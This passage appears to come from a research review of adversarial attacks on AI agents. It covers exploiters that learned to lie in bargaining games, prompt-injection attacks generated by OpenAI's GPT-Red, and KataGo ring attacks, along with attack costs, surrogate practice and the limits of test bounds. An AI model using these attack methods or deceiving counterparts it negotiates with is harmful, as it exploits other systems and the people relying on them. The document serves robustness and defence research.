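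Piche and colleagues report no games between their exploiters and other opponents, so it is also unclear whether the exploiters are weak against others, as the Go adversary was. An exploiter that fails against every model that remembers the rules would look much like the Go adversary, while one that earns more than other players from most models would be a competent, dishonest bargainer.

A simpler test would use a scripted opponent that always demands all ten coins and claims to hold the winning hand. The limp goalkeepers served the same purpose in the robot contests. If the script did as well as the trained learner, the victim's weakness would be broad enough to exploit without training.

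On present evidence, over-cooperation and gullibility explain these results better than a hidden blind spot. Two learners trained separately against different models told the same lie, which suggests that at least these two models share an easy mistake. Both models are from OpenAI and date from 2025, so newer models or models from other companies may not share it.

### An agent that a new learner did not exploit

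Piche and colleagues then trained an agent to cooperate without letting others take advantage of it, using a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better the agent did after taking it than it usually does. Write $A^1_t$ for the agent's own advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ for the other player's. Advantage Alignment strengthens the agent's action in proportion to

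$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more because $\gamma$ is below one. When the sum is positive, the second term strengthens actions that help the other player, and when it is negative, the term strengthens actions that hurt them. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate both help and harm. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term, and with $\beta = 0$ the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

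The method requires access to the other player's rewards only during training. The finished agent sees only what any player would see. The agents trained by self-play, and in half the games the other player was an earlier copy of the agent.

The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents and the unconditional cooperators are also trained models, because it is hard to write a fixed script for a game with free conversation.

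| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

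With greedy players the new agent earned 26.2, slightly less than the 27.5 it could have earned by being greedy from the start, because it begins by cooperating. It also took some advantage of partners who always cooperate.

For the main test, Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained a new learner against each, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. Over eight seeds, the learners found no way to exploit the agents and learned to cooperate instead. When an agent punishes greed, a learner earns more points by cooperating, even if it is trained only to maximize its own points. The frozen agent did well partly because its policy shaped what the other player learned, an effect that regret leaves out.

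Avoiding exploitation is easy on its own. A player who always demands all ten coins is guaranteed an average of 27.5 whatever the other player does. Combining this safety with the much higher rewards of cooperation is harder, and the method does not always manage it, since the agents ended up greedy in two of the eight training runs. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3, a model from another family, with the settings they had used for Qwen, and all three runs broke down into malformed text.

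As in poker and Go, a stronger attack might still succeed. All the learners used the same algorithm and were trained only to maximize their own reward. Training a learner on the difference between the two players' scores, as Guo and colleagues did in their attack on robots, would reward moves that hurt both players but hurt the victim more. A harder test would also start from the learner that had already learned to lie to GPT-OSS-120B, just as Tseng and colleagues restarted training from an adversary that could already build rings. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested robustness only by experiment, and that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define outside zero-sum games.

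### A negotiator trained against one seller

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a trained agent against a counterpart it had not trained with. The Trust-and-Split experiment lacks this comparison.

They trained a language model to buy things. The buyer was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, and the seller was a frozen copy of the same model. The two haggled over products from a dataset of Amazon listings for up to six turns. The buyer has a secret budget $B$, and the seller has a secret cost $C$. If they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

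$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

When the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, the buyer's reward is 1 if it pays exactly that cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. The buyer also gets 0 if there is no deal, and −1 if it offers more than its budget. When the cost exceeds the budget, any deal gives the buyer a negative reward, so it should walk away.

Liu and colleagues also had their software step in whenever the seller tried to sell below its cost, so that the buyer could not learn to exploit the seller by confusing it into doing so.

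The buyer first learned to open with low offers, then made them so low that the seller often refused to deal. After about 20 rounds of training it raised its offers slightly and reached more agreements. Later it lowered them again, but kept the seller talking for longer and still closed about 90% of possible deals. In one test the product was a cologne listed at $70, the buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and got the cologne for $30, a reward of 0.79. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its whole budget on its second turn.

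The next table compares the buyers on 128 products kept out of training. The first column of results is for the seller used in training. The second is for a seller not used in training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

| Buyer | Reward with the familiar seller | Reward with the GPT-5.4 seller | Deals closed with the GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 75% |
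| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 0.18 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.12 | 93% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.11 | 91% |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.01 | −0.27 | 61% |

The trained buyer lost nearly half its reward when the seller changed from Qwen3 to GPT-5.4. The other buyers, which had not trained against either seller, lost at least as large a share of theirs, so GPT-5.4 is evidently the harder seller for all of them. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as the next best, which suggests that most of what it learned against Qwen3 carries over.

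The buyer did better than its rivals against both sellers, so by the test used for the Go adversary, its advantage is bargaining strength rather than an exploit specific to one seller.

Liu and colleagues also instructed the familiar seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything. The trained buyer again earned the highest reward in each case, though its reward was only 0.12 against the seller told to refuse almost everything. These sellers are all one model with different instructions, so the results with them add less evidence than the result with GPT-5.4.

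The results don't rule out a weakness that language models share as sellers. If most of them lower their price when a buyer opens with a low offer and a firm tone, a buyer can learn to exploit this without being good at bargaining with people. The researchers did not test the buyer against human sellers. The smaller share of deals with GPT-5.4 also shows that the buyer loses some deals by bargaining hard, which would matter more to a shopper who needs the product.

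### GPT-Red and the missing attacker

Some adversaries use prompt injection instead of bargaining with a language model. They plant text in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow their instructions instead of its user's. Prompt injection closely resembles an adversarial policy because the attacker may change only a small, untrusted part of the victim's surroundings.

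*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find these attacks through a form of self-play. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. The attacker could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. OpenAI used roughly as much compute for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

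Some of the findings match those from Go. Wallace and colleagues report, without showing the data, that an attacker trained against a frozen defender worked mainly against that defender. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders at once, and attacks that succeeded on one did not always work on the other eight. Models that look similar from outside can thus have different weaknesses, as versions of KataGo did with the pass attack.

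Training against an attacker that keeps learning also made the defenders more robust. In a controlled comparison, they resisted attacks in tests kept out of training better than defenders that had trained against a fixed attacker. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training its production model GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in three main ways:

- They kept back the strongest of GPT-Red's attacks, along with whole types of task, and GPT-5.6 resisted between about half and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test.
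- They replayed attacks that people had written for a public competition in 2025, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them.
- They let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 directly, trying out drafts on it as it went, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

The third test is the most demanding because the attacker, GPT-Red, can adapt to the model it is attacking, although its network stayed fixed. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The test therefore measures how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained to resist, in partly new situations.

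The defended Go programs also did well until Tseng and colleagues trained the adversaries further against them. Wallace and colleagues report no such attack on GPT-5.6 after its training was complete, although the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play did face an attacker that kept learning.

The comparison with Go is inexact because a language model can resist many prompt injections with one general rule, which is to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. A model that has learned this rule well may hold up better than a Go program that has learned particular shapes. GPT-5.6's success on types of task it had not trained on is some evidence that it has learned more than a list of known attacks. But Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and they plan to train stronger attackers against later models. A useful measurement would be how much more training GPT-Red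 needs before it regularly beats a frozen GPT-5.6.

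## The argument from these results to unknown future counterparts

GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red, but a new attacker might find something that GPT-Red missed. The same doubt applies to any agent whose developers know only how it did with the counterparts they tried. The experiments on robots, Go programs and language models suggest a general argument:

1. A deployed agent stays fixed while the people and programs around it adapt.
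2. Its developers test it with a limited set of counterparts.
3. Strong agents can fail badly against counterparts outside such a set.
4. People can find or copy those counterparts, or the counterparts can arise without anyone intending it.
5. Good test results therefore put no bound on how often the agent will fail with future counterparts.

No single paper makes this whole argument. Gleave and colleagues assert that deployed agents stay fixed, and consider a frozen victim realistic for systems such as self-driving cars. Wang and colleagues also describe a trained model with static weights as the common case. Both groups showed by experiment that agents with good records can fail badly. Wang's group also suggests that an attacker could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. Piche and colleagues stress that agents can learn to exploit others just by pursuing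 their own rewards.

The claim about limited testing and the conclusion are both reconstructions, though the claim is hardly controversial. The researchers conclude less than this. Wang and colleagues say that better capabilities are not enough to make a system robust. Tseng and colleagues add that if developers cannot make agents robust in Go, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended applications.

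Taken literally, the conclusion would be true even if nobody had ever trained an adversary, because a sample never supports a prediction about a different population without some assumption that links the two. A drug trial in adults, for example, does not by itself show that the drug is safe for children. If every conceivable counterpart counts, it is also too easy to defeat an agent. Tseng and colleagues imagine an overwhelmingly strong opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human at the controls. Any program, however well it plays, does worse than a person against that opponent. The experiments matter because they concern counterparts that people have built, with a known amount of resources, and because the failures were so large.

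### How long an agent stays fixed

KataGo's developer keeps releasing new networks, so the agent is not quite as fixed as the argument assumes. By May 2023, after five months of training on ring positions, the newest network won all 50 test games against the original ring adversary while using only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days, after which it won 47% of its games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits. On 100 V100s, this training would take about 12 days. An update therefore protects an agent only if it removes the flaw, or if the next update arrives before attackers have adapted.

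Updating also makes old test results less useful. An agent that learns while in use is probably harder to attack, but its developers cannot test in advance the version that a counterpart will meet next month.

Monitoring can at least limit the damage. If an operator withdraws an agent after its first serious failure, an exploiter wins only once, or once for each copy in use. One such failure is acceptable for a Go program but not for a self-driving car. The operator also needs a warning sign other than the agent's own confidence, since KataGo usually predicted a win until just before it lost its ring of stones.

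Another option is to watch for users who query an agent in suspicious patterns. Tseng and colleagues mention defences of this kind, which track an attacker's past actions, as a possible change to their test conditions for KataGo. However, the operator can't detect an attacker practising on a private copy, because those queries never reach the operator.

### What 1,000 wins can establish

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games, each against an opponent drawn at random from some fixed mix, and loses none. If its true chance of losing a game were $p$, it would get through all 1,000 with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

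$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

so 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the agent's loss rate. The bound holds for that mix of opponents only.

The patched KataGo, which could not pass early, shows that an accurate loss rate against one opponent can fail to predict the loss rate against another. It won all 1,000 of its games against the pass adversary, which puts its loss rate against that opponent below 0.3%. It then lost all 1,048 of the games it played without search against the ring adversary.

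The number of opponents matters as well as the number of games. An agent that beats ten opponents 100 times each has been tested against a sample of only ten. If exploiters always win, they could still make up to 26% of the population that the ten came from, at the same 95% level.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one opponent in a million is an exploiter. A sample of 1,000 opponents would have about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a tester would need about three million opponents to raise that chance to 95%. At this stage the agent's users face little risk, because the agent loses to exploiters in only about one game in a million.

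Then someone publishes the exploit, and 5% of opponents start to use it. If they win 97% of their games, as the ring adversary did against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the agent's losses to them come to

$$0.05 \times 0.97 \approx 4.9\%$$

of all its games. This is 16 times the upper bound from the tests, although the agent has not changed and the testers made no mistake.

Test results would carry over if the mix of opponents could not change much. Suppose no opponent becomes more than $K$ times as common as it was in the mix that the testers sampled. Then the average loss rates satisfy

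$$L_{\text{future}} \le K\, L_{\text{test}}$$

With $K = 2$, a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.6%, which most users could accept. In the example, exploiters became 50,000 times as common, so $K = 50{,}000$ and the bound becomes 15,000%, which is useless because no rate can exceed 100%. Anyone who relies on a test record implicitly assumes that $K$ is small. That may be reasonable for a kitchen robot whose owners resemble the people who tested it, but not when opponents gain by copying whatever works.

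### Tests that search for failures

Developers can train an exploiter before they release an agent, rather than wait for one to turn up in a sample. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method and played it against a nearly perfect opponent, which won only 30% of what a worst-case opponent would have won. An adversary trained against the agent won 93% of the worst-case amount.

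An adversarial test uses a limited set of counterparts, including some built to make the agent fail. It measures the share of games won by an adversary that was trained by a particular method, with a particular amount of computing and kind of access to the agent. The result applies to that search, and a different method, amount of computing or kind of access can change it.

The ring adversary's training shows how much the computing budget matters. After 164 V100 days, the adversary could beat KataGo without search, but it almost never won at 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that search made KataGo safe. After 750 V100 days, less than five times that budget, the adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%.

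An attacker who has the victim's weights can copy them. Tseng and colleagues point out that a policy wins half its games against itself, so this attacker reaches a 50% win rate without any training. A useful claim about an attack therefore has to state what the attacker could see, and should count the attack as successful only if its win rate is well above 50%.

The attack on chess illustrates why the method matters. Timbers and colleagues ran it three times with similar results, but each run used the same method and the same kind of randomly initialized network. They suspect that the attacker never found a first win to learn from, and if so, repeating the attack would not help. They suggest first training the attacker's network on games the victim plays against itself, so that it has learned something about chess before it starts looking for exploits.

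A developer who spends more on adversaries than any likely attacker could afford has good evidence of safety against attackers who use similar methods. This is much stronger evidence than a list of victories over rival programs. But it doesn't show that the system is safe against a better method, and even the same method can do much better on another attempt, as when the ninth ring adversary beat KataGo versions that its predecessors had got stuck on.

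### How general the failures are

The evidence about undoubtedly superhuman agents comes from only one game. The robots were clumsy, the StarCraft II victim had demonstrated its strength only against scripted opponents, and nobody had established that the exploited language models were good at bargaining.

Even in Go, part of the evidence depends on how games are scored. In an early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues describe how their exploiter beat an AlphaZero-style Go program. It kept playing until the board was almost full, both sides passed, and it won because computer scoring left its dead stones on the board. Human players would have counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, so the objection to the pass attack applies here too.

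Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human, whereas language models in 2023 were still worse than people at many tasks. It had also learned a game in which each side tries to beat the other. They reason that if even KataGo can be exploited, many other systems probably can be too.

Tseng and colleagues give further reasons to expect robustness in Go. An attacker can choose only from the legal moves, a much narrower range of inputs than the free text a language model must accept. They argue that in a zero-sum game there is no fundamental trade-off between robustness and ordinary strength. People can also explain the ring attack to a novice, which suggests that a superhuman program should be able to learn the defence.

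However, the ring attack undermines part of this reasoning. KataGo's strength was a reason to expect it to be hard to exploit only if strong agents also tend to be robust, and the attack is evidence that a strong agent can lack robustness. KataGo may have been a typical victim or even an easy one. Wang's group acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go is unforgiving because a game can last for hundreds of moves, and losing one large group near the end can wipe out a lead built up over all of them. An agent in a more forgiving task might have equally bad blind spots that rarely affect the result.

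One counterexample is enough to show that superhuman strength does not guarantee robustness, but not how often strong agents in other fields have such flaws. The published cases are a poor sample for estimating that because researchers are more likely to write up attacks that worked, although the failed attack on chess and the weak results in Sumo Ants were published.

The claim also does not apply to some agents. Timbers and colleagues report that after 1,000 rounds of CFR+, a version of the regret-minimizing method used for poker, a policy for Leduc poker has an exploitability of only about 0.00001. This limits what any future opponent can gain against it on average. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for games as large as Go or Stratego, so the evidence there again comes from opponents that people have tried.

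### What an attack costs

The table compares how much training the adversaries received. Every attack in it succeeded against at least one version or setting of its victim. For adversaries that started from an earlier adversary, the figures include the earlier training. A dash means the paper does not give the share.

| Attack | Source | Computing for the adversary | Share of the victim's training | What the attacker used |
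|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot contests | Gleave and colleagues | 8 hours on 4 processor cores | 1.5% to 3% | Victim's actions |
| AlphaZero-style Go program | Timbers and colleagues | 68 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) for a day | – | Victim's network |
| KataGo, pass attack | Wang and colleagues | 20 V100 days | 0.1% | Victim's network |
| KataGo, original ring attack | Wang and colleagues; share as re-estimated by Tseng and colleagues | 2,223 V100 days | 10% | Victim's network |
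| KataGo of December 2023, gift attack | Tseng and colleagues | 1,865 V100 days | 6% | Victim's network |
| KataGo of May 2024, larger ring | Tseng and colleagues | 3,671 V100 days | 9% | Victim's network |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Tseng and colleagues | 7,337 V100 days | 26% | Victim's network |
| Transformer Go program | Tseng and colleagues | 2,632 V100 days | 467% | Victim's network |
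| GPT-OSS-120B, bargaining | Piche and colleagues | 56 hours on one H100 | – | Victim's replies |
| GPT-5 nano, bargaining | Piche and colleagues | About $300 | – | Victim's replies |

The raw compute totals are not directly comparable because the processors differ greatly. The shares are easier to compare, and all but one are well below 100%. The transformer program is the exception because its training was short and the adversary's total includes the compute used for the original ring attack.

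The table understates what it takes to make the first discovery. It leaves out failed runs, four of the five adversaries that Gleave's group trained for each victim, the time researchers spent tuning their methods, and most of the skilled work. The bargaining attacks also started from a language model that another company had already trained.

Once an attack exists, developing the next one can take much less computing. Of the 3,671 V100 days behind the larger ring, only 293 went into training against the May 2024 network, and the rest went into earlier adversaries. A person who learns the ring attack from published games needs no computing at all. For a widely used agent, one person may therefore do the work of finding an exploit that many others then use.

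Whether anyone would pay to discover an exploit depends on what the exploit is worth. Wang and colleagues were doing research, and few people would use six years of processor time to win at Go. An exploit against an automated trader could earn back the cost of finding it, and Timbers and colleagues name exploiting such traders as a possible misuse of their method. They add that the trader's developers could use the same method to find the weakness first.

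### Attackers without a copy of the agent

Nearly all the Go attacks relied on running the victim's network freely, which anyone can do with an open-source program. An operator can prevent this by keeping the agent private, which leaves the attacker with three other routes.

One way to find a winning strategy is to play against the deployed agent and learn from the results. The pass adversary needed about 92,000 training games and the ring adversary about a million. Wang and colleagues put the ring adversary on the KGS server, where it played a little over 2,300 games in a month. At that rate, someone who could play only one public copy of KataGo would need more than three years to train the pass adversary and more than 36 to train the ring adversary. Training would probably take even longer without access to KataGo's network, which both adversaries used to predict its replies.

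This obstacle disappears when an operator sells customers as many interactions as they want. Piche and colleagues attacked GPT-5 nano this way. An operator could limit the number of games per customer or watch for customers who always play the same game.

An attacker could also record the agent's behavior and train an imitation to practise on. Wang and colleagues describe this method but did not try it in Go. They cite Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), who used tens of millions of time steps to imitate simulated robots, and they expect a Go program to require even more.

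The easiest way to attack a private agent is to practise on a public program that shares its flaw. The ring adversary seldom beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, but people using the same idea have beaten both, as well as the closed-source FineArt. Keeping an agent private therefore gives some protection against a program trained to exploit a different agent. It gives much less protection against a person who understands the attack, if a public program shares the private agent's flaw.

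### KataGo's years in public

KataGo was in wide use for roughly three years before the first adversary against it appeared in 2022, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation. This record is evidence both for and against extending these results to unknown future counterparts.

The KataGo result suggests that people seldom stumble on such an exploit. Wang's group points out that human players on KGS can play the same unchanging bot repeatedly and adjust their play, and that they can even read KataGo's code and weights. In effect, the public had been attacking KataGo for years without finding the ring exploit. An owner who worries only about chance encounters can take some comfort from this.

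KataGo's flaw was there the whole time, but three years of use by people who knew the game well had not revealed it. Anyone who cited that record in 2022 as evidence that KataGo had no serious weakness would have been wrong. As in the sampling example, a clean record in ordinary use bounds only the rate of failures in ordinary use. If people had played a million independent games without a single ring loss, the 95% upper bound on the rate of ring losses would be about three in a million games, but that bound would have stopped applying as soon as players knew what to look for.

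The record would be more informative if Wang's group had reported the number of games, which we would need to calculate a rate. The researchers also say only that they knew of no earlier exploitation. KataGo might occasionally have lost a large ring to an amateur who mistook the loss for an ordinary blunder. And many people used KataGo mainly to analyze their own games, so they had no reason to look for ways to beat it.

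Public use does uncover some kinds of weakness. Wang and colleagues mention that KataGo's design already guarded against several known vulnerabilities of earlier Go networks, and its developer had added positions from a complicated opening that the program used to misplay. Ordinary players run into opening problems because every game has an opening. The ring and pass attacks require long stretches of bad moves that nobody would make without a reason. Years of use are therefore good evidence about situations that users often create, but not about those they avoid because they look like losing play.

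Soon after publication, other players reproduced the ring attack, used it on several programs and found new kinds of ring. The share of KataGo's opponents who try it has clearly risen, but no one has measured that share, so the 5% in the sampling example remains an illustration.

### Hostile and indifferent counterparts

A hostile counterpart will look for ways to make the agent fail. An indifferent one has its own aims and may never notice the agent's flaws, but it can still trigger one by accident, which is more likely when the triggering situations are common. Random and limp opponents almost never beat the runner in You Shall Not Pass, so an indifferent blocker would seldom have made it fail. The same kinds of opponent often beat the kickers in Kick and Defend, a weakness that a developer could have found quickly by trying a few odd goalkeepers.

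Indifferent counterparts can also do harm when there are many of them. Piche and colleagues cite a case from 2025 in which many crawlers, programs that collect text for training language models, competed to download from small code-hosting websites and took some of them offline. The crawlers' owners were using these sites and did not want to shut them down. The victims were websites, not trained agents, but a purchasing or driving agent could also meet a crowd of similar programs that nobody had included in its tests.

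The distinction between indifferent and hostile counterparts is less clear when a counterpart learns from its own rewards. The learner that lied to GPT-OSS-120B was rewarded only for its own points, and it learned to exploit that model because doing so earned more points. Where one side can gain from another's mistakes, developers should expect some initially indifferent counterparts to end up acting as hostile ones would.

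The table gives the strongest conclusion that the evidence allows from each step of the argument.

| Step | Hostile counterparts | Indifferent counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays fixed | Attackers can work on an agent for as long as it goes unchanged. Updates help if they remove the flaw or come faster than retraining. | It matters little whether the agent is fixed, except that changing it makes old tests less relevant. |
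| Tests cover a limited set | Tests support claims only about the attack methods, access and computing that the testers tried. | Tests bound the failure rate while the mix of counterparts stays close to the tested one. |
| Strong agents can fail outside the set | This is established for Go. Elsewhere it is a serious possibility unless someone has shown that exploitability is low. | Some flaws are broad enough to set off by accident. Others may go unnoticed through years of use. |
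| Such counterparts can be found, copied or arise | For an agent that attackers can run or query freely, a search costing a fraction of its training may be enough, and copying costs far less. | Chance encounters can be very rare, but exploiters can become common where exploitation pays. |

For hostile counterparts, then, the original conclusion is nearly right. Good results against ordinary opponents put no useful bound on failure against someone looking for a weakness. If the developers searched for weaknesses and found none, that gives limited assurance, which depends on how hard and how cleverly they searched. The exception is an agent with provably low exploitability.

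The conclusion is too strong for indifferent counterparts. Test results do bound the failure rate as long as future counterparts resemble the tested ones, and KataGo's users relied on this for three years without harm. But the resemblance may need to be very close, because the cooking agents' worst scores fell sharply with new partners from the same training procedure as the old ones.
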